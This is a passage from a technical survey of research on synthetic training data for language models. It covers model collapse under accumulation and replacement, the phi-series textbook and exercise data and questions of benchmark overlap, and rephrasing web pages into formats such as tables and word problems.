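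Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved this for linear regression with d parameters, where E = σ²d/(T − d − 1) and σ² is the variance of the noise. The result limits how much harm synthetic data can do, but it doesn't show that synthetic data helps. A developer who kept the original observations and discarded the synthetic ones would keep the error at E.

Generating more synthetic data in each generation is an alternative to keeping the original data, but the amount has to grow quickly. If the synthetic batch grows in proportion to the generation number, the errors add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) shows that faster than linear growth is enough when the estimates are unbiased. For example, doubling the batch every generation keeps the total error below twice the first generation's error. Biased estimates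 need even faster growth than unbiased ones.

In *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, Dey and Donoho (2024) extend the constant π²/6 beyond linear regression. They derive it for exponential families, which are distributions, such as the normal and Poisson, that depend on the data only through a fixed list of summary statistics. Logistic regression works the same way. They show that an estimate from accumulated data, at any generation, is at least as good as one from 61 percent of the real data alone (6/π² is 0.61). Under replacement, the estimate at generation G is only as good as one from 1/G of the real data.

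The proof assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed while the data grows, that the true distribution belongs to the model family, and that the input features never change. The last layer of a language model fits the proof's form because it is a logistic regression over the next token, but its input features change as the network trains. Dey and Donoho also tested classifiers for small photographs that used features from already trained networks. Loss still rose over the generations under accumulation, though more slowly than under replacement.

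*Collapse or Thrive* calculates how much variance accumulation preserves in a normal distribution. With n new values per generation, the expected variance approaches sin(π/√n)/(π/√n) of the original, or 98.4 percent when n is 100. Under replacement, the variance drifts to zero.

### A fixed training budget

One drawback of accumulating data is that the hundredth model must train on a hundred times as much data as the first. *Collapse or Thrive* examines a middle regime in which all the data is kept but each model trains on a random sample of constant size. By the hundredth generation, only about 1 percent of that sample is original.

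In that paper, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues compared the regimes in five settings: fitting normal distributions, drawing smooth curves through scattered points, linear regression, pretraining small models on TinyStories, and fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2 models to follow instructions. Loss in the middle regime was always higher than under full accumulation and lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off.

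Dey and Donoho simulated a million runs of a hundred generations but could not tell whether the error truly levels off. In the simplest case, an average estimated from large samples, extending the sum above shows that it does. Each generation now adds two errors to the pool, one from the observations the model happened to draw and one from the fresh batch. Pooling divides both by the number of batches, so the pool's total error stays bounded. The model then adds a last sampling error of its own, and the limit is (π²/2 − 2)E, or about 2.93E.

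| Training data | Generation 2 | Generation 10 | Generation 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic batch only | 2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| Synthetic only, batch size growing linearly | 1.5 | 2.93 | 5.19 | none |
| Random sample of everything, fixed size | 1.75 | 2.65 | 2.90 | 2.93 |
| Everything | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

The figures are multiples of E. With a fixed budget, a model loses about as much accuracy as it would if two thirds of its real data were removed, and nearly all of that loss occurs by the tenth generation.

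In another experiment in *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan and colleagues tested whether the number of real examples or their share of the training data matters more. They had a fine-tuned Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters write 55,000 usable responses, mixed these with real ones in many proportions, and fine-tuned a new model on each mixture. Both affected the loss on real text. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding some synthetic ones helped, and the best number to add was also close to 1,024. With more real examples than that, synthetic data almost always hurt, and a set of only real examples could beat a mixture that contained ten times as many real examples.

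The gain in the small sets may well come from distillation. The generator had probably learned from all of the roughly 12,000 real examples, so its responses would have given a student model with only 128 of them some access to the rest.

### Generators that are wrong in the same way every time

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much darker conclusion about mixing. Their model is again a linear regression, but the synthetic examples follow a slightly wrong rule. Call the true rule w and the synthetic one w + δ, and let c² be the average squared difference between the answers they give. If a share p₂ of the examples is synthetic and the model cannot tell which, a fit to a large data set lands on a compromise, w + p₂δ. Its excess error, meaning the error beyond unavoidable noise, is approximately

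σ²d/n + p₂²c²,

for n examples and d parameters. The first term shrinks as the data set grows and the second does not. More data in the same proportions eventually stops helping, and the floor disappears only if the synthetic share goes to zero.

Dohmatob and colleagues give 1 percent as an example of a share large enough to cause this, and *Context Collapse* (2026) quotes the result with 0.1 percent. Neither figure is a threshold, because the formula has a floor at any constant share, and a smaller share only lowers it. Suppose the synthetic rule is off by as much as the noise (c² = σ²). A share of 1 percent then puts the floor at a ten-thousandth of σ², and the two terms are equal only when there are 10,000 examples per parameter. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter version trained on 15 trillion tokens, fewer than 2,000 per parameter. If the formula carried over to language models, stray synthetic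 text at a 1 percent share would have little noticeable effect. At a share of 10 percent, the two terms would be equal at 100 examples per parameter.

They tested the idea on language by having a GPT-2 model of 124 million parameters imitate a collection like TinyStories, which another model had written. With moderate amounts of synthetic text in the training data, the model improved more slowly as tokens were added. They expect the improvement to plateau eventually, but their experiments did not reach that point. Because the comparison holds the total number of tokens fixed, the slowing could come from the added synthetic text or from the smaller amount of original text. In a separate test on synthetic text alone, larger models did better than smaller ones until the training set passed about 30 billion tokens, and then did worse.

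This theorem and the π²/6 bound are compatible because they concern different errors. In the accumulation sums, the generator is wrong only because it saw a finite sample, so its error shrinks as the batches grow, and each generation's new error points in a random direction. In Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, c² stays the same however much data there is, as it would if the generator always sampled at a low temperature.

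The two papers also define collapse differently. After ten generations of accumulation, the training set is ten times larger and the error is 1.55 times what it was at the start. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say this model has avoided collapse because its error is bounded. By the standard of *Strong Model Collapse*, it has collapsed because ten times as much data did not reduce its error.

Knowing which examples are synthetic helps only in a limited way, by making it possible to ignore them. Dohmatob and colleagues worked out the best weight to give synthetic examples when every example is labeled by source, and found that it goes to zero as the data grows.

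A systematic error harms a regression partly because the regression has to fit one line to two sets of points. A language model can avoid this compromise by learning that there are two kinds of document. If it learned the mixture perfectly, it would give any real document at least p₁ times the probability that a model of real text alone would give, where p₁ is the share of documents that are real. Its loss on the whole document would then be at most log(1/p₁) higher. With a quarter of the stories original, that is 1.39, or 0.007 per token over a 200-token story. This may explain why accumulation worked about as well at a temperature of 0.3 as at 1 in the TinyStories runs, although three quarters of the text came from badly skewed generators.

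If asked to write a story, the same model would imitate those generators three times out of four. Its output would be much narrower, but its loss on real text would barely rise. The face generator that could reconstruct glasses but hardly ever drew them had the same problem. So the loss, which nearly all the accumulation experiments measure, is weak evidence of whether a student's own writing has lost variety.

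### One data point from outside

In *Lost in Retraining*, later published in *Physical Review Letters*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) studied how little outside data a closed loop needs. They used exponential families and, in every round, fit a new model to M examples from the last one. Maximum likelihood makes the new model's averages match those of its training sample, so the expected value of each average stays the same from round to round. Each average is therefore a martingale, like the variance in the previous section, and eventually gets stuck. In one example, a model of independent up-or-down switches ends with every switch pointing the same way.

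If each round also includes one observation from outside, this need not happen, however large M is. One real example among a million synthetic ones can make a difference because the random error in each round is also small. The error has a typical size of 1/√M and no preferred direction, so it takes about M rounds to carry the model far from its starting point. The outside observation moves the model by only about 1/M each round, but always toward the truth, so over M rounds these steps add up to a comparable distance.

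Regularisation, which penalises parameters for moving away from preset values, also prevented collapse in some of their models. It did not prevent collapse in a Poisson example, but adding one outside observation per round did.

Models that avoid collapse can still become much less accurate. Jangjoo and colleagues give a formula for the long-run behaviour of the loop. When the task is to estimate the mean of a normal distribution with known spread, the formula implies that a model with one outside observation per round ends up about as accurate as one trained on two real observations, even if the first model learned from millions.

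Rare items fare no better. Suppose a model only reproduces surnames, in a world with a vast number of surnames that are all rare. Any two names in its output can be traced back through the training sets of earlier rounds. In each round, there is a 1/M chance that both go back to the same example and a 2/M chance that one of them came from outside. The first happens before the second one time in three, so the two names are identical a third of the time. The model has avoided total collapse, but its output is only about as varied as if it used three surnames equally often.

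Both the collapse and the rescue take roughly M rounds, so nobody will see either with realistic sample sizes. Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks have far more parameters than their theory assumes, and they present the analysis as a starting point. Their result is about exponential families, and it gives developers no reason to think that a tiny amount of real text will protect the tail of the distribution.

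### Models that train on one another

The experiments so far follow a single lineage of models. *Collapse or Thrive* suggests that in the most realistic scenario, synthetic text from many models accumulates on the web alongside a continuing supply of new real data. Vu, Reeves and Wenger study networks of models in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025).

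A simple calculation gives a rough idea of what could happen. Suppose ten developers each estimate the same number from their own T real observations, so that each estimate has an error of E. Each developer's model then generates T synthetic observations, and all ten developers train new models on the combined synthetic data. Each new estimate averages ten independent errors, which contributes E/10, and the sampling noise in the 10T synthetic observations contributes another E/10. The error falls to a fifth of its original size, even though the new models train only on synthetic data. This happens because each new model is distilled from all ten original models, so each developer benefits from the real observations that the other nine collected.

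The ten models also become identical after a single round. If the web's variety came partly from having many authors with different habits, ten models that train on one another would remove some of that variety even as each became more accurate. If the developers keep using replacement, every later round adds another E/10.

The gain depends on the models making different mistakes. If all ten developers had begun with the same crawl and the same T observations, their first models would agree, pooling would average ten copies of one error, and the result would be 1.1E. Averaging would also not remove the effect of a shared practice, such as sampling at a low temperature. Large developers draw on much of the same public web, so language models probably fall somewhere between the two cases, but the formulas cannot be used to determine where.

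### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Much of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. Papers often used several of them, and often didn't state which. Some definitions concern the loss on real data, some the shape of the distribution, and one the value of additional data. Accumulating synthetic text alongside the real text prevents some of these kinds of collapse but may not prevent others.

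| What "collapse" means | Under accumulation |
|---|---|
| Loss on real data rises catastrophically | Has not happened in these experiments |
| Loss rises at all, compared with training on real data only | Happens in the regression theory and with faces |
| Loss grows without limit over the generations | Ruled out for regression and similar models |
| Variance shrinks to nothing | Ruled out for normal distributions |
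| More data no longer improves the model as it used to | Happens if the generator has a constant error |
| Distinct kinds of real data vanish or blur together | Faces kept the main kinds |
| Rare real items disappear | Faces lost glasses and accessories |
| The model produces things that real data would never contain | Not measured, though the stories stayed coherent |

Schaeffer and colleagues found one case in which two groups drew opposite conclusions from the same graph. Alemohammad and colleagues had repeatedly trained an image generator on faces, with synthetic pictures accumulating alongside the real ones. The measure of error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues regarded any increase as collapse and concluded that keeping the real data only delays it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only error that grows without limit as collapse, and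 cited the plateau as evidence that accumulation prevents it.

The 2023 version of the original collapse paper also uses more than one definition of collapse. It first defines collapse as the loss of the tail and the blurring of distinct kinds of data, but its theorem about normal distributions shows the error growing without limit. The error grows because the mean moves further and further from its true value. Shrinking variance cannot be the cause, since a variance that falls to zero can add only a fixed amount of error.

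Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, also start from the conflicting results, but attribute them to differences between the experiments in model design and in the proportion of real to synthetic data.

Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that loss will not rise catastrophically or without limit if developers keep accumulating data and improving its quality. They are less sure whether synthetic data will change how much models gain from larger training sets. Several of them also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* and *Collapse or Thrive*, so the reassuring side of the debate depends heavily on one group. However, Dey and Donoho point to two other teams that independently reached similar conclusions about accumulation.

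They expect models to lose rare items and some distinct kinds of real data, but they do not know how many or how fast. They also point out that researchers had linked the replacement and accumulation regimes only to the loss, not to the other senses of collapse.

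## Textbooks written by a model

In the TinyStories runs, each generator imitated the text it had trained on, so it could at best reproduce that text. Developers usually want synthetic data to supply something the student's corpus lacks, such as a patient explanation of a sorting algorithm, so they ask a stronger model to write it. This is distillation on a large scale. DatologyAI, a data-curation company, calls such methods generator-driven and contrasts them with rephrasing, in which a small model rewrites existing web pages.

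### A billion tokens of Python lessons

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made the approach famous in *Textbooks Are All You Need* with phi-1, a Microsoft model of 1.3 billion parameters that writes Python. They read samples of ordinary code from the web and thought most of it was poor teaching material, full of settings and fragments that depend on other files. So they assembled their own data, less than 7 billion tokens in total. About 6 billion were real code that a classifier had picked for its educational value. GPT-3.5 wrote the rest, which included just under a billion tokens of textbooks and 180 million tokens of exercises, each a short description of a function followed by its solution.

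If GPT-3.5 had simply been asked for a textbook many times, it would have written much the same one each time, even with some variation in the instructions. Gunasekar and colleagues borrowed a remedy from TinyStories, whose prompts had required each story to use a few randomly chosen words. Their textbook prompts specified a topic and a target audience, and their exercise prompts specified the name of the function. The variety therefore came largely from lists outside the model rather than from its own sampling. The researchers did not disclose some details of the method.

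HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 short programming tasks on which the model's code must pass tests. Phi-1 solved 50.6 percent. StarCoder, with 15.5 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, solved 33.6 percent, or 40.8 percent with a specially written prompt. Google's PaLM-Coder, with 540 billion parameters, solved 35.9 percent. GPT-4 (67 percent) and WizardCoder (57.3 percent) did better than phi-1, but phi-1 did slightly better than GPT-3.5 (47 percent), which generated phi-1's synthetic training data.

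Despite the paper's title, the exercises contributed far more than the textbooks. A smaller version with 350 million parameters solved 12.2 percent of the tasks after training on unfiltered code and 17.7 percent after training on filtered code. Adding the textbooks raised this to 20.1 percent, and fine-tuning on the exercises raised it to 45 percent. The exercises also made the larger model better at using software libraries that they never mentioned, which suggests that they helped the model apply what it had learned from real code.

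Phi-1 did much worse when a prompt contained grammatical mistakes, which Gunasekar and colleagues attributed to the uniform language and style of its training data.

### Overlap with the tests

Phi-1's exercises have the same format as HumanEval tasks, a description of a function to complete, and critics suspected that the early Phi models had in effect practised on the test. Gunasekar and colleagues searched the exercises for runs of 13 words shared with HumanEval and found four, all coincidental. They then used a looser measure of similarity, which compared the meaning and structure of the code, to delete every exercise that resembled a HumanEval problem. The strictest version of this filter removed 354,000 of the 880,000 exercises. Phi-1 retrained on the rest solved 45.1 percent of HumanEval, still ahead of StarCoder's 41.5 percent with its special prompt.

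The paper's own breakdown is less favorable than the total. By the loosest standard of similarity, 116 of the 164 problems had a close match among the exercises.

| Model | 116 problems with a match | 48 problems without |
|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | 59.5% | 29.2% |
| phi-1, retrained without look-alikes | 52.6% | 27.1% |
| StarCoder, special prompt | 45.7% | 31.2% |

Phi-1's whole 17-point lead over StarCoder on HumanEval came from problems that resembled its exercises, and about half of that lead remained after the similar exercises were deleted. A separate team also wrote 50 unusual new problems, and GPT-4 graded the answers. Phi-1 scored 52 percent and StarCoder 51. Gunasekar and colleagues call phi-1's score significantly higher, which is hard to reconcile with a one-point difference. Still, resemblance to a test doesn't explain how phi-1 matched a model twelve times its size after training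 on less than a hundredth as much data.

A year later, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, found the same mixture of overlap and real ability. They hired people to write 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic questions. People found the new problems no harder, solving about four from either set in 15 minutes. Nearly every Phi and Mistral model did worse on the new set. Phi-2's score dropped by 6 percent, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama 2 model with over 25 times its parameters.

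Leaked test questions probably explain only part of the drop. Zhang and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the size of a model's drop and the probability it assigned to the GSM8k questions. They suggest that some developers collect training data that resembles the benchmarks. Developers who train on generated exercises can very easily do this, even by accident.

### The recipe for phi-4

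*Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) extended the method from Python to general knowledge and common sense. GPT-3.5 wrote about 20 billion tokens on 20,000 topics, and Microsoft trained three 1.3-billion-parameter versions of phi-1.5. The version trained only on filtered web data solved 17.2 percent of HumanEval. The version without web data solved 34.1 percent, and the version trained on both web and synthetic data solved 41.4 percent.

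By December 2024, when Microsoft released phi-4, it was deliberately including a large share of organic text in the model's training data. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) gives the mixture used to train the 14-billion-parameter model on about 10 trillion tokens.

| Source | Share of training | Unique tokens | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
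| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Code, partly synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Books, academic papers and similar | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

Synthetic data, including the rewritten pages, made up at least 55 percent of phi-4's training tokens but, leaving code aside, only about 18 percent of its unique tokens. The model was trained on the synthetic text many times and on most web pages about once.

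The 40 percent also drew on existing text. Abdin and colleagues made 50 types of synthetic data, each starting from seeds. Many of the seeds were passages from web pages, books and code repositories, selected for difficulty and educational value. A model turned the passages into exercises, discussions and reasoning tasks, then criticised and revised its own drafts. Small errors in a seed could badly damage the text derived from it, so the team cleaned the seeds meticulously. They also collected tens of millions of questions from websites and found them much more effective than synthetic questions.

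Many of the questions lacked a reliable answer, so the researchers had a model answer each one several times and took the most common answer as correct. They discarded questions as too easy if every attempt gave the same answer, and as too hard or ambiguous if the attempts were entirely inconsistent. For code, they ran tests.

One of their experiments tested whether a fixed training budget is better spent on repeating synthetic text or on reading new web pages. They took models already trained largely on web pages and continued training them for the same number of tokens, with either 4 or 12 passes over one synthetic collection and fresh web text for the remainder. The models with 12 passes scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. That is many more passes than Chai and Xiong's figures would support for ordinary text, but this experiment compared repeated synthetic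 text only with new web text, in models that had already read a great deal of web text, on a test that resembles schoolwork.

### Good at problems, poor at facts

Phi-4 scored 56.1 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 80.4 on MATH, a set of competition problems. GPT-4o, which Abdin and colleagues describe as its teacher, scored 50.6 and 74.6. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, phi-4 scored 3.0 and GPT-4o 39.4.

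The SimpleQA score exaggerates the weakness. Microsoft trained phi-4 to decline questions it couldn't answer, but the scoring favours guessing. A model that gets 6 percent right and 94 percent wrong scores slightly higher than one that gets 3 percent right, 3 percent wrong and declines the rest. Phi-4 is also small, at 14 billion parameters, and other models of that size did little better.

In a controlled experiment, Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model entirely on synthetic data and compared it with phi-3-medium, an earlier model of about the same size trained on both synthetic and web data. The new model scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval and 4.9 higher on MATH, but 14.8 lower on TriviaQA, a quiz of general knowledge. When rewritten web pages replaced half of its training data, the gap on TriviaQA shrank to 7.7 points and the lead on MATH grew to 8.1.

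One reason for this pattern is that methods recur and most facts don't. Thousands of exercises can all teach long division, but the result of one by-election can't be worked out from the result of another. Each minor fact has to appear in the text for a model to learn it, and a generator asked for a textbook will write about the major ones. The phi-1.5 textbooks had about a million tokens per topic, or a thousand passages of a thousand tokens. If the generator includes a minor fact in an average of one such passage out of 10,000, there is only about a 10 percent chance that the fact appears at all.

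Abdin and colleagues' case for synthetic data suggests another reason. A person may work out a solution elsewhere and then write the answer first, so a model that reads from left to right can't follow how the answer came about. A generator produces each token from the ones before it, so its reasoning comes in an order that a student model can learn to predict. They call this a form of "spoonfeeding". But a reader can't predict a surname or a date from the words before it without already knowing it, and text that is easy to follow step by step tends to have few names and dates.

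Extra computation also improves reasoning more than recall. If a generator solves a problem 60 percent of the time and its wrong answers are scattered, the most common answer among many attempts will almost always be right. A student trained on those answers may learn to give them on its first attempt, which may be part of why phi-4 outperformed its teacher. More attempts will not help with a fact the generator never learned, such as who won an election.

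Phi-4's training mixture was therefore a compromise, and Abdin and colleagues kept a substantial share of web text in it to protect factual knowledge. In trials with models of 7 billion parameters, a mixture with more synthetic data scored slightly higher on average than the chosen one, but 3 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Another mixture, which divided most of its tokens between synthetic data and filtered web pages, scored 6.9 points higher on TriviaQA but lower on nearly every other test. Phi-4 still sometimes invents a biography when asked about a plausible human name.

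Phi-4's developers also addressed the old suspicion that models do well on benchmarks by memorising answers. They removed training text that overlapped with about 20 test sets, and they tested phi-4 on American school mathematics competitions held in November 2024, after they had collected the training data. The last three candidate versions all averaged above 89 points out of 150, and phi-4 outscored much larger models. Memorised answers therefore can't explain these scores. But phi-4's exercises had prepared it for competition problems, and the test cannot show whether it reasons equally well on other kinds.

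### Open attempts

Microsoft did not release its textbooks, and others tried to reproduce them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data sets, published Cosmopedia in 2024. It contains 25 billion tokens written by Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, which took more than 10,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors. The team put most of its effort into the prompts, varying the seed material, format and intended audience to cover many topics with few duplicates.

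In November 2025, the French company Pleias released SYNTH, a collection of about 80 billion tokens. Its generators used grounded generation, drawing their content from Wikipedia articles rather than from memory. According to *It's All Training* (2026), a small fine-tuned model reads a paragraph and writes a question about it, and another writes a chain of reasoning and an answer. Each paragraph goes through this process a hundred times. Six properties of the question, including difficulty, language and the kind of person asking, vary at random, because a large model with rotating instructions had kept using a narrow range of phrasings. In a fifth of cases, the right response is a refusal, a correction or a hedge.

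Pleias chose about 58,000 articles, most from a list of vital topics that Wikipedia's volunteers maintain. It used only the introduction for roughly 40,000 of the listed articles. The announcement, *SYNTH* (2025), claims that covering more tasks and sources solves most of the problems people associate with model collapse.

The resulting models perform well for their training budgets. One with 600 million parameters, trained on 158 billion tokens, came within 4.7 points of the similarly sized Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests, although Qwen3 had trained on more than 200 times as much text. The SYNTH model also beat two models of identical design by 16 to 17 points, but those had trained on English Wikipedia and on educational PDFs, so the result does not show how SYNTH compares with a good general web crawl.

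Pleias also asked its models about 500 of the Wikipedia subjects that SYNTH covers, and checked each claim against the article. The articles supported 41.7 percent of the claims made by the 600-million-parameter model, against 29.5 percent for Phi-4-mini, a later Microsoft model six times its size. Pleias then tried 600 subjects outside SYNTH. Its largest model declined to answer on 67 percent of them, up from 20 percent on the subjects SYNTH covers, and the precision of the answers it did give fell from 82 to 62 percent. OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about as many parameters at a time, declined on only 7 percent and kept a precision of 81 percent. Grounding had made the small models accurate about what was in their sources and taught them to recognise much of what was missing, but it could not teach them about subjects outside those sources.

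### Against filtered web text

Niklaus and colleagues compared whole data sets under equal conditions by training a separate model of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens from each and averaging its scores on 12 benchmarks. DCLM, a web crawl filtered for quality, ranked first.

| Data set | What it contains | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM | Filtered web pages | 13.77 |
| Nemotron-HQ-Synth | Rewritten web pages | 13.54 |
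| REWIRE | Rewritten web pages | 13.49 |
| Ultra-FineWeb | Filtered web pages | 13.00 |
| FineWeb, best-rated pages | Filtered web pages | 11.82 |
| Cosmopedia | Generated textbooks and similar | 10.33 |
| SYNTH | Questions and answers from Wikipedia | 10.03 |
| FineWeb, worst-rated pages | Web pages rated poor | 8.83 |

Both attempts to replace web text did worse than every filtered crawl and beat only pages that a classifier had rated as having little educational value. Several of the researchers had worked on Cosmopedia, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

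The test may be somewhat unfair to SYNTH. All the benchmarks are in English, but about a fifth of SYNTH's text is not. Pleias also trained its own models for far longer relative to their size, and on a format that includes a chain of reasoning, which these benchmarks do not require. But Pleias advertises SYNTH as a way to learn a lot from few tokens, so a short run should have suited it.

SYNTH's low score also suggests that grounding is not enough if there are few sources. Text rewritten from a web crawl, which the next section covers, is grounded too, but it draws on far more pages than SYNTH's 58,000 articles.

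Niklaus and colleagues rewrote Cosmopedia as tutorials, which were useful when the model also trained on organic text. A model trained on equal parts of the tutorials and Cosmopedia itself scored 10.36. When they replaced the Cosmopedia half with FineWeb's best-rated pages, the score rose to 13.88, about two points higher than with those pages alone.

Other comparisons also show that generated textbooks work poorly as the main training data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* covers more than 1,000 models and reports that textbook-style data led to notably higher loss in many domains, especially when the training budget was small, while rephrased text performed better. DatologyAI reports that 8-billion-parameter models trained on *BeyondWeb* (2025), its own collection of rewritten pages, scored 5.1 points higher than those trained on Cosmopedia.

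Developers have since used generated lessons mainly as a supplement. *MixtureVitae*, by Nguyen, May and colleagues, imitated phi-4's recipe with 422 billion tokens, mostly from permissively licensed sources, and included reasoning and instruction examples in pretraining. In mathematics and code, where phi-4 had also gained most, the resulting models strongly outperformed models trained on data without such licence limits. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes a model made by fine-tuning phi-4 on worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini, which left the mixture of organic and synthetic pretraining data unchanged. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) finds that generated textbooks work better when the generator plans them as whole books, but it uses them for mid-training, after a model has already trained on web text.

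## Rewriting web pages

Rephrasing applies grounded generation to a whole web crawl. A generator restates each page in another style or format, and the student trains on the result, usually together with organic text. Because the page supplies most of the content, the generator can be much smaller than the models that write textbooks from memory.

### One page in four formats

Here is an invented page of a kind that is common on the web:

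> finaly got round to Hobday's mill on saturday!! its £4 in and £2 for kids, shuts at 5 but last tour is 4. when theres a good wind they grind 30 kilos of flour an hour, Mr Hobday reckons his grandad got 50. bring a jumper its baltic up there

Asked for an encyclopedia entry, a generator might write:

> Hobday's Mill is a working windmill open to visitors. Admission is £4 for adults and £2 for children. The last tour starts at 4 p.m., and the mill closes at 5 p.m. In a good wind, it produces 30 kilograms of flour an hour.

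For question-and-answer pairs, it might ask when the last tour starts and answer 4 p.m., then ask whether a child pays half the adult price and answer yes. As a table, the page becomes:

| Item | Detail |
|---|---|
| Adult ticket | £4 |
| Child ticket | £2 |
| Last tour | 4 p.m. |
| Closing time | 5 p.m. |
| Flour per hour in a good wind | 30 kg |

Developers often also ask for a question about the table, such as how long the mill stays open after the last tour starts (one hour). A word problem might read: "A windmill produces 30 kilograms of flour an hour. How much does it produce in 7 hours? 7 × 30 = 210, so it produces 210 kilograms."

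A student trained on all four versions sees the same few facts several times in different words, with the relations between them spelled out. All four versions leave out the spelling mistakes, the slang ("baltic" means very cold), the advice about the jumper and Mr Hobday's claim about his grandfather. The word problem drops nearly everything, including the name of the mill, and the generator invented the seven hours. Rephrasing therefore keeps much more of the source than a textbook written from memory would, but each format omits different details.

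### From paraphrase to production

Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) introduced the method, under the name WRAP, in *Rephrasing the Web*. They had Mistral 7B, an open model, rewrite passages from a web crawl called C4 in four styles: language simple enough for a toddler, Wikipedia-style prose, terse and difficult prose, and questions and answers. They limited passages to 300 tokens because Mistral tended to lose information from longer ones. They trained the student models on equal amounts of original and rewritten text so that the models would still learn to handle messy writing.

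A student of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 85 billion organic tokens and as many rewritten ones averaged 49.4 percent on eight general tests, against 47.4 for a student trained on the organic tokens alone. Some of that gain may be distillation, since about 0.8 of the two points came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and Maini and colleagues suspect that the generator corrected misconceptions as it rewrote. They nevertheless hold that rephrasing helps a student learn faster but cannot teach it anything new. Simple alterations, such as swapping in synonyms and deleting words at random, worked much less well than rewriting.

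Nvidia's *Nemotron-CC* (2024) extended the method to about two trillion tokens and varied the instruction according to each page's quality. It turned lower-quality pages into Wikipedia-style paraphrases, and higher-quality pages into condensed versions, lists of facts, textbook-like passages, or up to eight questions of different types with their answers.

In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) rewrote pages that developers usually discard, since quality filters can remove up to 99 percent of a crawl. In their method, REWIRE, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 first reasons about a page's purpose and then writes an improved version, adding material where the page is thin. A classifier keeps the best tenth of the results, and about 82 percent of those came from pages that the usual filter would have rejected. On an average of 22 tests, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect,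 a 7-billion-parameter student model scored 0.445 with the rewrites and 0.420 without them. Doubling the supply of organic pages instead raised the score only to 0.425.

DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* changed the number of formats, using generators that turn pages into many kinds of text. The company found that gains from a single style, such as textbooks or conversational questions and answers, levelled off as training went on, while gains from the varied collection kept growing. In a test with little organic text, a student averaged 45.5 when trained on 10 billion organic tokens read twice, 46.2 on 20 billion distinct organic tokens, and 50.4 on half organic text and half *BeyondWeb* rewrites. DatologyAI has a commercial interest in the result, and outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because the company has not released this collection.

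By 2025, developers were using the method to train some of the largest models in use. *BeyondWeb* lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 as models whose developers had reported substantial use of rephrasing, gains from it, or both. The principles have since become routine. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers a different family of open models from Kimi K2, describes an approach to data that puts diversity first and relies on grounding in real data, with no verification in many of the pipelines.

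### When a mixture beats organic text

For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, researchers at Meta trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used Mistral 7B to rewrite pages from an unfiltered crawl, either in clean, well-organised English or as questions and answers. They then measured the trained models' loss on organic English text from sources such as Wikipedia.

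Student models trained only on rewrites did no better than those trained on the crawl. But those trained on a mix of one third rewrites and two thirds crawl reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster at large training budgets. The curves behind this finding are extrapolated to 8 trillion tokens, forty times the largest run, so the advantage at commercial scale is a projection.

In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text in the training mix was near 30 percent. For questions and answers, the best share started near 50 percent and fell toward 30 as models and budgets grew. For generated textbooks, it was often below 5 percent in small runs. High shares of rewritten text also worked less well for larger models. A two-thirds share was slightly better than one third when only the data grew, but slightly worse when only the model grew.

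The rewritten text used a slightly narrower vocabulary than the crawl, and the crawl's word frequencies were closer to those of the test text, yet models trained on mixtures of the two did better than models trained on the crawl alone. The researchers estimated the loss that an unlimited model would reach with unlimited data, and the estimate was lower for every mixture than for the crawl alone. Dohmatob and colleagues' regression formula would predict the reverse, but it assumes that the real training data follow exactly the rule on which the model is tested. An unfiltered crawl differs systematically from Wikipedia and books, and rewriting may correct part of that error.

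### Word problems, tables and tutorials

Niklaus and colleagues tested which choices in rephrasing matter by changing one at a time, generating over a trillion tokens in the process. As in their comparison of whole data sets, they trained student models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores over 12 benchmarks. By default, half of the training tokens were FineWeb's best-rated pages, and the other half were rewrites by Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with a billion parameters, of pages from the same collection.

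| What the student read | Average score |
|---|---|
| Word problems + organic pages | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question + organic pages | 14.83 |
| Varied questions and answers (*Nemotron-CC*) + organic pages | 14.58 |
| Lists of frequently asked questions + organic pages | 14.45 |
| Tutorials + organic pages | 14.30 |
| DCLM, organic only | 13.77 |
| Continuations of the page + organic pages | 13.73 |
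| Guided rewrites (REWIRE) + organic pages | 13.72 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrases + organic pages | 13.14 |
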